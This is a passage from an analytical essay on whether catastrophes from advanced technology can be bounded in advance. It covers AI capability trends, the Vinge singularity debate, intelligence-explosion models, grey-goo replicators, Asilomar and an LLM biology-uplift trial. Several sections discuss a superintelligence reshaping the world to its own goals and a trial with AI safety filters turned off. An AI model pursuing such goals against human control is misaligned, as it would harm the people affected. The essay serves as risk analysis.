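Jumps that are rare in any one technology become fairly common across many. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year. If a hundred dangerous abilities each jumped at that rate, there would be one jump every ten years on average. If the jumps were independent, as in the Poisson model, the chance of at least one in a decade would be about 63%. The rate is uncertain because the sample is skewed and covers long histories in which most of the jumps happened after 1800. Even so, a surprise is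 more likely with several dangerous fields than with one.

### A steady index and an abrupt test

AI Impacts examined only two trends in AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Neither jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress at once. More recent progress looks smooth or abrupt depending on whether it is measured by a broad index or a single test.

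The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for its o1 in December 2024 and 150 for its GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, put OpenAI's newest model at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Progress on the index has sped up, but the recent rise has been steady.

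Progress looks much more abrupt on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reported a best score of 0.5% for the leading AI models when it released the test in March 2026. It reported 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. At its usual pace, the Epoch index would have risen by only about 7 points over the same months.

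Part of the difference comes from how people run the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with another on the same day. The jump is also small by AI Impacts' measure. The best score rose by 30 points in the four months to July, then by another 32 points in about six weeks, which put it three or four months ahead of the earlier pace. But this measure may understate the problem in a fast-moving field, because six weeks is very little time for people to prepare for a new ability.

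A steady rise in general ability can produce an abrupt rise on one test in at least two ways. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such puzzles. At 90% it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36% and at 98% it solves 67%. Most of the improvement in the score comes at the end, after a long period in which it barely moved.

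The other way is through averaging. Suppose there are 40 tests, and every three months systems go from 0 to 100% on one of them. The average score then rises by 10 points a year for ten years, even though each ability arrived suddenly. The Epoch index is more sophisticated than a plain average, but it too can rise smoothly while particular abilities jump. Someone who watches only the index might correctly forecast next year's score without knowing whether the next new ability will be proving theorems or breaking into computers.

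### From capability to consequences

A smooth trend gives people some idea of how long they have to prepare. If they know the level at which a technology becomes dangerous, they can extend the trend to that level and attach probabilities to the dates, as Farmer and Lafond did for solar prices. But they cannot learn that level from the trend.

Steady improvement in a technology can produce a sudden jump in its effects. Suppose that each copy of a self-copying program tries to enter 20 machines before someone deletes it, and that its chance of success per attempt starts at 3% and rises by half a percentage point a year. Its reproduction number, R, is 0.6 in the first year and 0.9 in the fourth, so the average outbreak grows from 2.5 copies to 10. In the sixth year, R is 1.1, the average outbreak size has no finite limit, and about 18% of releases keep growing.

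Kurzweil tells a similar story about a lake where the lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1% of the water when the owner goes on holiday, and when he returns a few weeks later they have covered all of it and killed his fish.

Conversely, a jump in a technical record may have very little effect. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure that apparently never filled its cargo holds. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for only about a month. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

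Progress may also jump on a measure that people aren't watching. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, although the evidence is weak. An analyst in 1945 who tracked only the cost of explosives might have seen nothing unusual, and would not have known how much damage a single bomb could do to a city.

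## Does superhuman intelligence make the future unknowable?

Extending a trend works only while its causes stay roughly the same. Vinge thought that minds far above the human level would change those causes so much that trend extrapolation, and every other kind of forecast, would fail. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes this as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". If that is literally true, nobody can set a useful bound on anything that happens afterwards, and the polycatastrophic claim follows without its other premises.

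I. J. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had left out the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. It might copy parts of itself and merge them with parts of other minds, so that the idea of a self, and with it ordinary notions of good and evil, might no longer apply.

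The argument that superhuman intelligence makes the future unknowable has two steps. The first is that people cannot understand the reasons or methods of a mind far above their own, so they cannot predict what it will do. The second is that if they cannot predict its actions, they cannot predict the outcome. The second step is easy to miss, and it often fails. A patient who knows nothing about surgery cannot predict a surgeon's individual actions during an appendectomy, but can reasonably expect the appendix to be removed.

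In 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that thirteen sent comments and Vinge answered them. Two weeks of open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. Vinge noticed that the most common objection this time was to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He was used to hearing instead that nobody could build a machine with human-level intelligence.

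### A wall or a fog

The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that people used "the singularity" for at least three separate claims: that progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence appears, and that nobody can predict what follows. He thought the third might be false even if the other two were true. It is a very strong claim, because it covers everything people could ever learn about the world after the singularity, as well as what they know now. Bostrom added that anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not foresee how any present action would affect what came afterward.

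That is a drawback of believing that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unknowable, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. The drawback may also be smaller than Bostrom thought. People who can't predict what follows superhuman intelligence have no reason to prefer one way of developing it to another, but they may still have a reason not to develop it if they value what they have now.

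Hanson objected to the goldfish analogy, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans, he argued, have a general language and sciences that already describe many kinds of mind, so a person could grasp the general nature of a much more capable one. A few weeks earlier, Hanson (1998) had written in *Incomprehensible Minds* that if a superintelligence were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, this would suggest "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a wall.

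Whether the future is hidden by a wall or a fog matters to anyone who wants to set a bound. With a wall, nothing people know now applies after a particular date. If uncertainty instead grows with time, as it does in Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts, a forecaster can still say something about the first few years. But Hanson's argument is about understanding, and people can understand a kind of mind without knowing what it will do. Psychologists, for example, know a great deal about human minds but cannot say who will win an election ten years from now.

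In an exchange of posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested that people might predict the few aspects of superhuman behaviour that matter to them, even if the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between insects and people. He reasoned that insects' instincts contain a simple model of the world that works fairly well for dealing with people. A butterfly avoids large animals, which protects it from some of the humans who try to catch it, and lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive in human company.

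Finney's examples are less comforting about catastrophes. A butterfly's instinct helps it escape a child with a net but doesn't warn it of the plough that destroys the meadow. Lice and cockroaches are also a biased sample, because they are among the species that did well. Natural selection shaped their instincts by killing insects with worse ones, and people can't use that method to limit a catastrophe in advance.

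Michael Lorrey, another participant, thought the singularity was a horizon that moves with the observer. If people become more intelligent as they approach it, they will see further, and it will always lie ahead of them. Vinge agreed that people who became more than human might see it that way. He still preferred "singularity", because "horizon" suggests that the same people persist through the change. He compared the change to an embryo of a few cells growing into a child, whom few people would describe as an embryo with enhancements.

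Vinge's point about identity makes it harder to limit in advance what kinds of harm could occur. Suppose a million people merge their minds into one. That could count as a million deaths, none or something in between, depending on what a person is, and no forecast of the technology would settle the question.

### What Vinge was willing to defend

Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He held that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's argument about abstract thought. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, although a more level-headed view had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

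He described a superhuman creature that would fit the milder view. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human's, but it would draw on an enormous unconscious organisation that collected and compared information, like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It might be easy to talk to, but people would find it hard to check its advice.

Vinge also listed signs that would show which future was coming. Someone who took the wall literally would have less reason to do this. One possible future had no singularity because of a rule he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same fixed amount to software effectiveness, so a millionfold improvement in hardware would add only about twenty times that amount. Vinge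 did not claim that the rule was true. He said that repeated failures of large software projects would be evidence for it, while the success of methods borrowed from biology would suggest that the singularity was coming.

His worst case was an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good. He imagined both sides taking very big risks in the final hours, and thought the result might be human extinction, though he did not claim to know how it would come about.

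In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Nine days later he had lost patience because Vinge would not defend his views on how soon and how fast the change would come. Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

That seems a little unfair, because even the mild claim has consequences. The less people understand a technology, the more likely they are to overlook something that makes it grow or stops it. Vinge's second claim therefore supports the view that bounds will be harder to set after superhuman intelligence appears, but it is far from showing that nobody could set one.

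### Predicting the winner without the moves

A chess example associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took part in the 1998 debate, illustrates how an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A weak player can predict that a grandmaster will beat them but not which moves the grandmaster will make, because anyone who could reliably predict those moves would play as well as a grandmaster.

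Chess ratings give this some precision. In the Elo system, a player who is rated D points above an opponent should score an average of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. As the gap widens, the weaker player finds the moves harder to foresee and the result easier. Numbers may not make up for the difference in skill. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, recall a game of 1999 in which Garry Kasparov played against "the world". Tens of thousands of people analysed the game and voted on the moves, with suggestions from four world-class players, and Kasparov won.

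This assumes that the stronger player wants to win. A grandmaster who is letting a child win will lose, and her skill makes the loss more certain. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that she is trying to win and a 30% chance that she is trying to lose. If her rating is 800 points higher than her opponent's, the observer should give her about a 70% chance of winning. That estimate would barely change if she were far stronger, because more skill would not reduce the observer's doubt about her goal.

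The example also makes forecasting look easier than it is in the real world. A game of chess can end in only three ways, all listed in the rules. Even a correct forecast that White will win leaves out how many pieces White will sacrifice. People who worry about a superintelligence are in the position of the pieces. They want to know what will happen to them, and they can't infer that from a forecast that the superintelligence will get what it wants unless they also know how its goal affects them.

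Bostrom proposed using goals to predict the world after the singularity. A superintelligence with advanced technology could make the world conform to its values, so a forecaster needs to ask what those values will be. Bostrom suggested listing the values that influential people will probably hold when someone builds the first superintelligence. Each value corresponds to an end state that contains as much of the valued thing as possible, and the world would then follow a fixed course towards one of these end states.

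The method replaces a question about unimaginable technology with one about human motives, which people know something about. But it assumes that the superintelligence will have its creators' values, and Bostrom said that this holds only if nobody makes a serious mistake. If somebody does, its goal might not be on the list. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one, but someone might do so by accident.

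Even if we know a superintelligence's goal, we may be unable to predict most details of the future it would create. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence whose goal is to maximize pleasure. Nobody knows what arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or whether it would include any humans.

He also thought people could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If he is right, a superintelligence's enormous reach is one of the easiest things to foresee about it, but foreseeing this does not put a useful limit on the consequences.

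### Limits that apply to any mind

People can sometimes rule out an outcome without knowing anyone's goals. The physicist Michael Nielsen centred his comment on this point. He split Vinge's thesis into three hypotheses: that AI will dominate every area where people care about being dominant, that nobody can make predictions beyond that point, and that new technology will do anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict.

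Nielsen doubted the first because very intelligent beings may not want to dominate everything, or be able to. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition. Vinge agreed that nothing dominates the bacteria. He added that superintelligences might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on a neutron star, but that second- and third-rate ones might stay behind among the humans. The comparison with bacteria gives little comfort, because people can destroy a particular colony just by cleaning a kitchen, even though bacteria as a whole have flourished alongside them.

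Nielsen responded to the second hypothesis by arguing that people can predict an event when they have grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Forecasts about a world with dominant AI may be much less reliable, but they could still be better than treating every future as equally likely.

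His answer to the third was that people do not yet know what the laws of physics allow. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that had been available since the 1920s. Theories that people already accept may imply other limits on future technology that no one has noticed. Computer science also sets limits. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to find the output of a possibly gigantic logic circuit from a short description of it. Researchers have proved that no ordinary program, meaning one that makes no random choices, can solve it efficiently in every case. Nielsen thought the proof also covered quantum computers, but that remains a conjecture. A description a few hundred symbols long may represent a circuit with 2²⁰⁰ gates, or about 10⁶⁰. A machine that checked 10⁵⁰ gates a second would need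 about 500 years to work through them one by one.

Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal a human can state and objectively measure would be attainable, but he later accepted that Nielsen had found clear exceptions.

Physical limits hold for a mind of any ability, so superhuman intelligence cannot make the future entirely unknowable. Most of these limits, however, are useless for containing a catastrophe. Nothing can travel faster than light, which protects other stars but nobody on Earth, because light covers a distance equal to the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds. The rule against copying unknown quantum states does not stop programs or viruses from copying themselves, since they don't need to copy such states. Nielsen conceded that his constraints were arguably not the most interesting ones, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political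 and economic institutions.

### How much time people would have

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, thought those institutions would limit a superintelligence, which would have to wait for experimental results, raise money and win the cooperation of people and firms. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity noticeably improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who had proposed the "resistive term", similarly argued that any group that raced ahead would still need supplies, and protection from the people it left behind.

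Vinge replied that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure. More himself made an exception for a world in which mature nanotechnology and robots arrive before the superintelligence. Both points imply that the brakes work only while the superintelligence depends on other people. The brakes would also do little to slow an escaped virus or a self-copying machine, since neither needs anyone's money or consent.

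By this stage Hanson thought the real disagreement was about speed. Most thoughtful people would accept that another billion years of progress could produce a world nobody can now envisage, while Vinge expected about as much change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, whether brains or chips. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of brains, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Finney answered that computers might still have done too little of the world's thinking to make a difference, and that the effect might appear only after they passed a threshold.

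Yudkowsky had described how such a threshold might work. In his example, researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and computers then take over the research. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so the speed would become infinite after four years. In the debate among Finney and colleagues, Hanson objected that doubling the number of people who design chips would hardly halve the time they need. The programmer Damien Sullivan added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and saw no reason why this loop should become explosive. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the story only to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it plausible.

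The story assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. Hanson doubted this, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. MacAskill and Moorhouse state the condition more carefully, for AI that improves its own software without extra hardware. For progress to be fast and sustained, each doubling of research effort must at least double performance, many times in a row. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, the acceleration soon fades.

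A simple model shows how sharply the result depends on this. Let r be the number of times performance doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to its performance, each doubling of the total takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | Progress continues but slows |
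| 1 | The same | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | Growth without limit in about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling |

When r is close to 1, as with an epidemic's reproduction number, a modest error in estimating it can change the forecast from a slowdown to an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several areas of software that put r above 1, and they think the loop is about as likely as not to make progress accelerate. They also expect progress to level off eventually, as any real process must, but possibly only after efficiency has risen a millionfold.

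Their main forecast does not depend on this loop. They estimated in 2025 that the world's research effort was growing by less than 5% a year. If 2025 trends continued until AI did as much research as people, the amount of AI research would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, tenfold from more efficient models and 2.5-fold from more computers to run them. They conclude that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Mathematics and computer science would move faster than fields such as drug development that rely on slow or expensive experiments.

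To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of the last hundred years squeezed into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

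Like More, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human institutions to be slow. More expected this to hold the superintelligence back, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse expect institutions to fall behind the technology, leaving too little time to learn by trial and error. More's argument fits inventions that need factories, customers and permits. But when an invention spreads by itself, slow institutions delay only the response to it, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument fits better.

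MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast the period that Vinge's wall was supposed to hide, by following trends past the point where AI matches human researchers. They forecast how fast technology will change, but say much less about what the changes will be. Their list of challenges includes destructive technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated, and it has a separate entry for "unknown unknowns". At the historical rate found by AI Impacts, a hundred dangerous abilities would produce about one surprising jump a decade. If technological progress became ten times faster and the jumps became ten times more frequent, there would be about one a year, and a regulator who needs two years to write a rule would face about two more before finishing it.

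## Self-copying machines and engineered organisms

Whether anyone can usefully bound the damage from a self-copying machine or microbe depends on what would limit the copying and how well people understand that limit. Scientists have argued about this for decades, both for machines that assemble copies of themselves from molecules and for living cells that people have altered or built.

### Grey goo

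In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle name Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the earliest scientists to worry publicly about self-copying machines, in a 1972 lecture. The American engineer Eric Drexler made the worry famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. His "assemblers" were molecular devices that would build things, including copies of themselves, by guiding reactive molecules into precise positions. Drexler warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day might crowd out real plants, and that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

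People came to call this scenario grey goo, although Drexler noted that the replicators need not be grey or gooey. They would win by outcompeting living things.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made a first attempt to quantify the danger of "ecophagy", the eating of the biosphere. Freitas asked how quickly it could happen and whether anybody would notice in time.

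He started with the copying time. The simplest machine that could live off all kinds of natural matter would need at least about 70 million atoms. With two arms, each placing about a million pieces a second, it might copy itself in 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

Freitas put the mass of all living things at about 5 trillion tonnes, of which 23% is carbon, so machines made mostly of diamond-like carbon could reach a total mass of about 1.2 trillion tonnes by consuming them. A single machine would have to double about 109 times to reach that mass, which would take three hours at 100 seconds per doubling. Freitas arrived at about two hours by assuming that each new part starts work as soon as it is finished. He was not much worried about the machines consuming the ground, because ordinary rock contains too little usable energy to run them.

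The machines also need time to travel. At a typical wind speed of 10 metres a second, they would take about a month to cover the Earth from one release site, which would slow down an accident. A well-prepared attacker could avoid this delay by releasing them from many evenly spaced sites. Covering the Earth would take three days from a hundred sites and 40 minutes from a million.

Waste heat is the most important limit in Freitas's analysis. He took from Drexler an estimate that building such machines would give off about 100 million joules (100 MJ) of heat per kilogram. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by warming up and radiating more of it into space. If T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, Freitas's simplified Earth radiates 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts and absorbs 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. The two balance at 281 K, or 8 °C. If the machines release E joules and the temperature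 must not exceed T, they need at least

E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

seconds. At 100 MJ per kilogram, processing all living matter gives off about 5 × 10²³ joules. A planet 4 °C warmer than normal sheds about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbs, so the job takes about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months. Freitas chose 4 °C because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming immediately. Machines that worked faster would make the planet hotter and be easier to detect.

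He repeated the calculation for other temperatures and for machines that waste less energy. These are the shortest times he found for the final doubling:

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Water boils at 100 °C, which would spoil the food. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for an effective defence.

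### How much comfort the numbers give

Hal Finney, who had taken part in the 1998 singularity debate, admired Freitas's calculations but doubted his conclusion. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that 100 MJ per kilogram is Drexler's figure for machines whose designers were not trying to save energy. Green plants already need only 38 MJ. At 10 MJ per kilogram, a scenario that Freitas had timed at seven months would take about three weeks, and Drexler thought 0.1 MJ possible in theory. Freitas had already partly answered this objection by arguing that early machines would waste energy, especially if they had to digest every kind of living matter.

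Freitas's own numbers suggest another reason to doubt the 20-month figure. He estimated that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat assumed in that figure. Machines that got all their energy from living matter could not give off more than that, and a planet 4 °C warmer could shed it in about four months. Freitas noted that the machines might run out of chemical energy before they had used all the carbon.

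The heat limit also takes effect late, starting to slow the machines in the seven-month scenario only when they weigh 50 million tonnes in total. A single machine could multiply to that mass in less than three hours if it had enough food within reach. Before then, any warning would have to come from local hot spots, so Freitas recommended continuous infrared monitoring by satellite.

Freitas's least reassuring case is a machine that floats in the air, takes its carbon from carbon dioxide and runs on sunlight. Such machines might copy themselves in about 46 minutes, and they would darken the sky completely after two days. People watching for a 1% loss of sunlight would have about three and a half hours' notice. A detector a million times more sensitive would add only about ten and a half hours, because their population grows a millionfold in that time. Growth would stop being exponential once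 the machines shaded each other, and Freitas thought that defenders could then catch up. He described a fleet of flying robots that would drag a fine net through the entire atmosphere in a day.

To protect all plants and animals, Freitas imagined 10²¹ microscopic robots that would inspect every cell about once a year. Finney's main objection was that grey goo could destroy the world several times over before anyone could build these robots. Finney thought they would be among the most sophisticated products of nanotechnology imaginable, while the attackers in the same paper are less efficient than grass. Freitas and Merkle later conceded that effective countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy, but still expected them to be feasible.

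Freitas found a bound on the speed of the catastrophe but not on its size, since the worst case is still the loss of the entire biosphere. A bound on speed helps only if somebody can use the time it allows, and that time depends heavily on the efficiency of a machine that nobody has built.

### Factories that stay where they are

By 2004 Drexler was arguing that nobody needed to build anything like grey goo. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, accepted that the laws of physics allow a runaway replicator but held that useful manufacturing does not require one. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that systems that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture with molecules, and complained that fear of runaway machines had diverted attention from more serious matters,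 such as competition between states.

The alternative is a small factory that sits on a desk. It cannot move around or digest leaves, and it works only while someone supplies prepared chemicals, power and instructions. One factory could make the parts for another, so their number could double repeatedly, but people would have to install and supply the new factories each time. An abandoned factory would make no copies, so its reproduction number in the wild would be 0.

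This is a much better bound than the one from waste heat. It does not depend on detecting anything or having a defence ready, and engineers can check it by inspecting the design. However, it limits only accidents by people who choose that design. The existence of a safer factory would not deter someone who wanted to build a machine able to consume the biosphere. Freitas, too, thought such a machine was highly unlikely to arise by accident and would need a long, deliberate effort.

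### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought Drexler's assemblers were impossible. If he was right, they need no further limit. In a 2001 article he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would often bond to them and not come off.

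*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler replied that he had never proposed assemblers with fingers for handling individual atoms. His assemblers would hold whole reactive molecules in position and let the atoms rearrange as the molecules reacted. He cited enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) as examples of precise chemistry done without fingers.

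Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make the materials of living bodies but not steel, silicon or most of what modern technology uses. If Drexler meant something as selective as an enzyme but able to work without water, he added, that would be a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler answered that he meant neither. Inside a factory, conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together, and because each molecule would meet only its intended partner, most unwanted reactions would never start. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but rarely the one you want. He had seen no good argument that more than a very few reactions work reliably this way.

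Smalley's first objection was to a design that Drexler was not defending, but his later question about how many reactions would work is a fair one. Only experiments can answer it, and Drexler had calculations but no working assembler. Uncertainty about whether a machine is possible is a weak basis for a bound on its consequences, since one success would remove that bound.

Nobody appears to have built a free-living replicator of Drexler's kind as of October 2026. The closest systems depend on a laboratory for their parts and stop copying themselves without human help. In 2017, researchers at New York University reported small rafts of folded DNA that doubled in number with each cycle, but only when the experimenters supplied fresh DNA and alternated heat, cold and ultraviolet light. In 2021, another American group showed that clumps of frog cells can push loose cells together into new clumps,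 which do the same for a few generations.

Even if Smalley was right, his argument covers only dry machines. Bacteria are self-copying molecular systems that work in water. Smalley thought that any water-based replicator would have a long list of vulnerabilities. That is true of natural bacteria, but biologists have had to ask whether it would remain true of engineered ones.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists first seriously asked whether they could limit the consequences of genetic engineering in advance. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, settled in people's intestines and passed on genes that cause cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 new techniques had made it much easier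 to join DNA from different species, and many laboratories were about to start doing so. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from tumour viruses.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They had very little evidence about the risks, so they matched precautions to their best guesses. Physical barriers would keep the bacteria inside the laboratory, and as a biological barrier, researchers would use strains too weak to survive if they escaped. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the methods then available. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas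 into detailed guidelines in 1976.

Researchers could then measure risks they had previously guessed at. In the late 1970s a team at the National Institutes of Health put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The viral DNA was far less infectious in the bacteria than in the virus. The institutes began to relax their rules at about the same time. Recombinant bacteria have been making human insulin for patients since 1982, and nobody has traced an epidemic to gut bacteria carrying recombinant DNA.

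It is hard to say how much of this good record was due to the precautions. But the original danger was probably smaller than people had feared, because laboratories went on working without an epidemic after the rules became looser, and the mouse experiments also suggest a smaller danger.

A clean safety record also puts an upper limit on the risk, but only for experiments like those already done. If researchers have done a million similar experiments and none has started an epidemic, they can be about 95% confident that the chance per experiment is below three in a million. That limit doesn't apply to a new kind of organism or to someone who wants to cause harm. The organisers of Asilomar had deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda.

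### Skill as a limit

In 1975 so few people could do this kind of work that a good share of them attended a single conference. Lack of skill still limits who could make a dangerous organism. Many people worry that AI will weaken this limit, because language models now score higher than experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with real laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the ordinary Internet. The other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the steps of making a virus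 from its genetic sequence. The trial involved a harmless virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the models mainly by how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high.

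The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. They afterwards fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together, which estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74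 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users came to trust the models somewhat less over the weeks.

Hong and colleagues warn against using the upper end of that range, 2.6 times, as a worst case. The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real novice would have to find, and never required them to carry a single project through from beginning to end. On the other hand, it used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, and the participants had had only four hours of training with them. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The figure also estimates only how much AI raises a beginner's chance of success, not what a successful beginner could make or how much AI might help an expert.

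### Mirror life

Even the best laboratories cannot yet make some organisms, such as mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. People might eventually be able to make one, but evolution could not produce one from an ordinary bacterium, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

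In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) asked scientists not to try to make mirror cells. The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to make such cells. Most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. The lead author, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that by 2024, many of the researchers who had attended a US National Science Foundation meeting five years earlier had also changed their minds.

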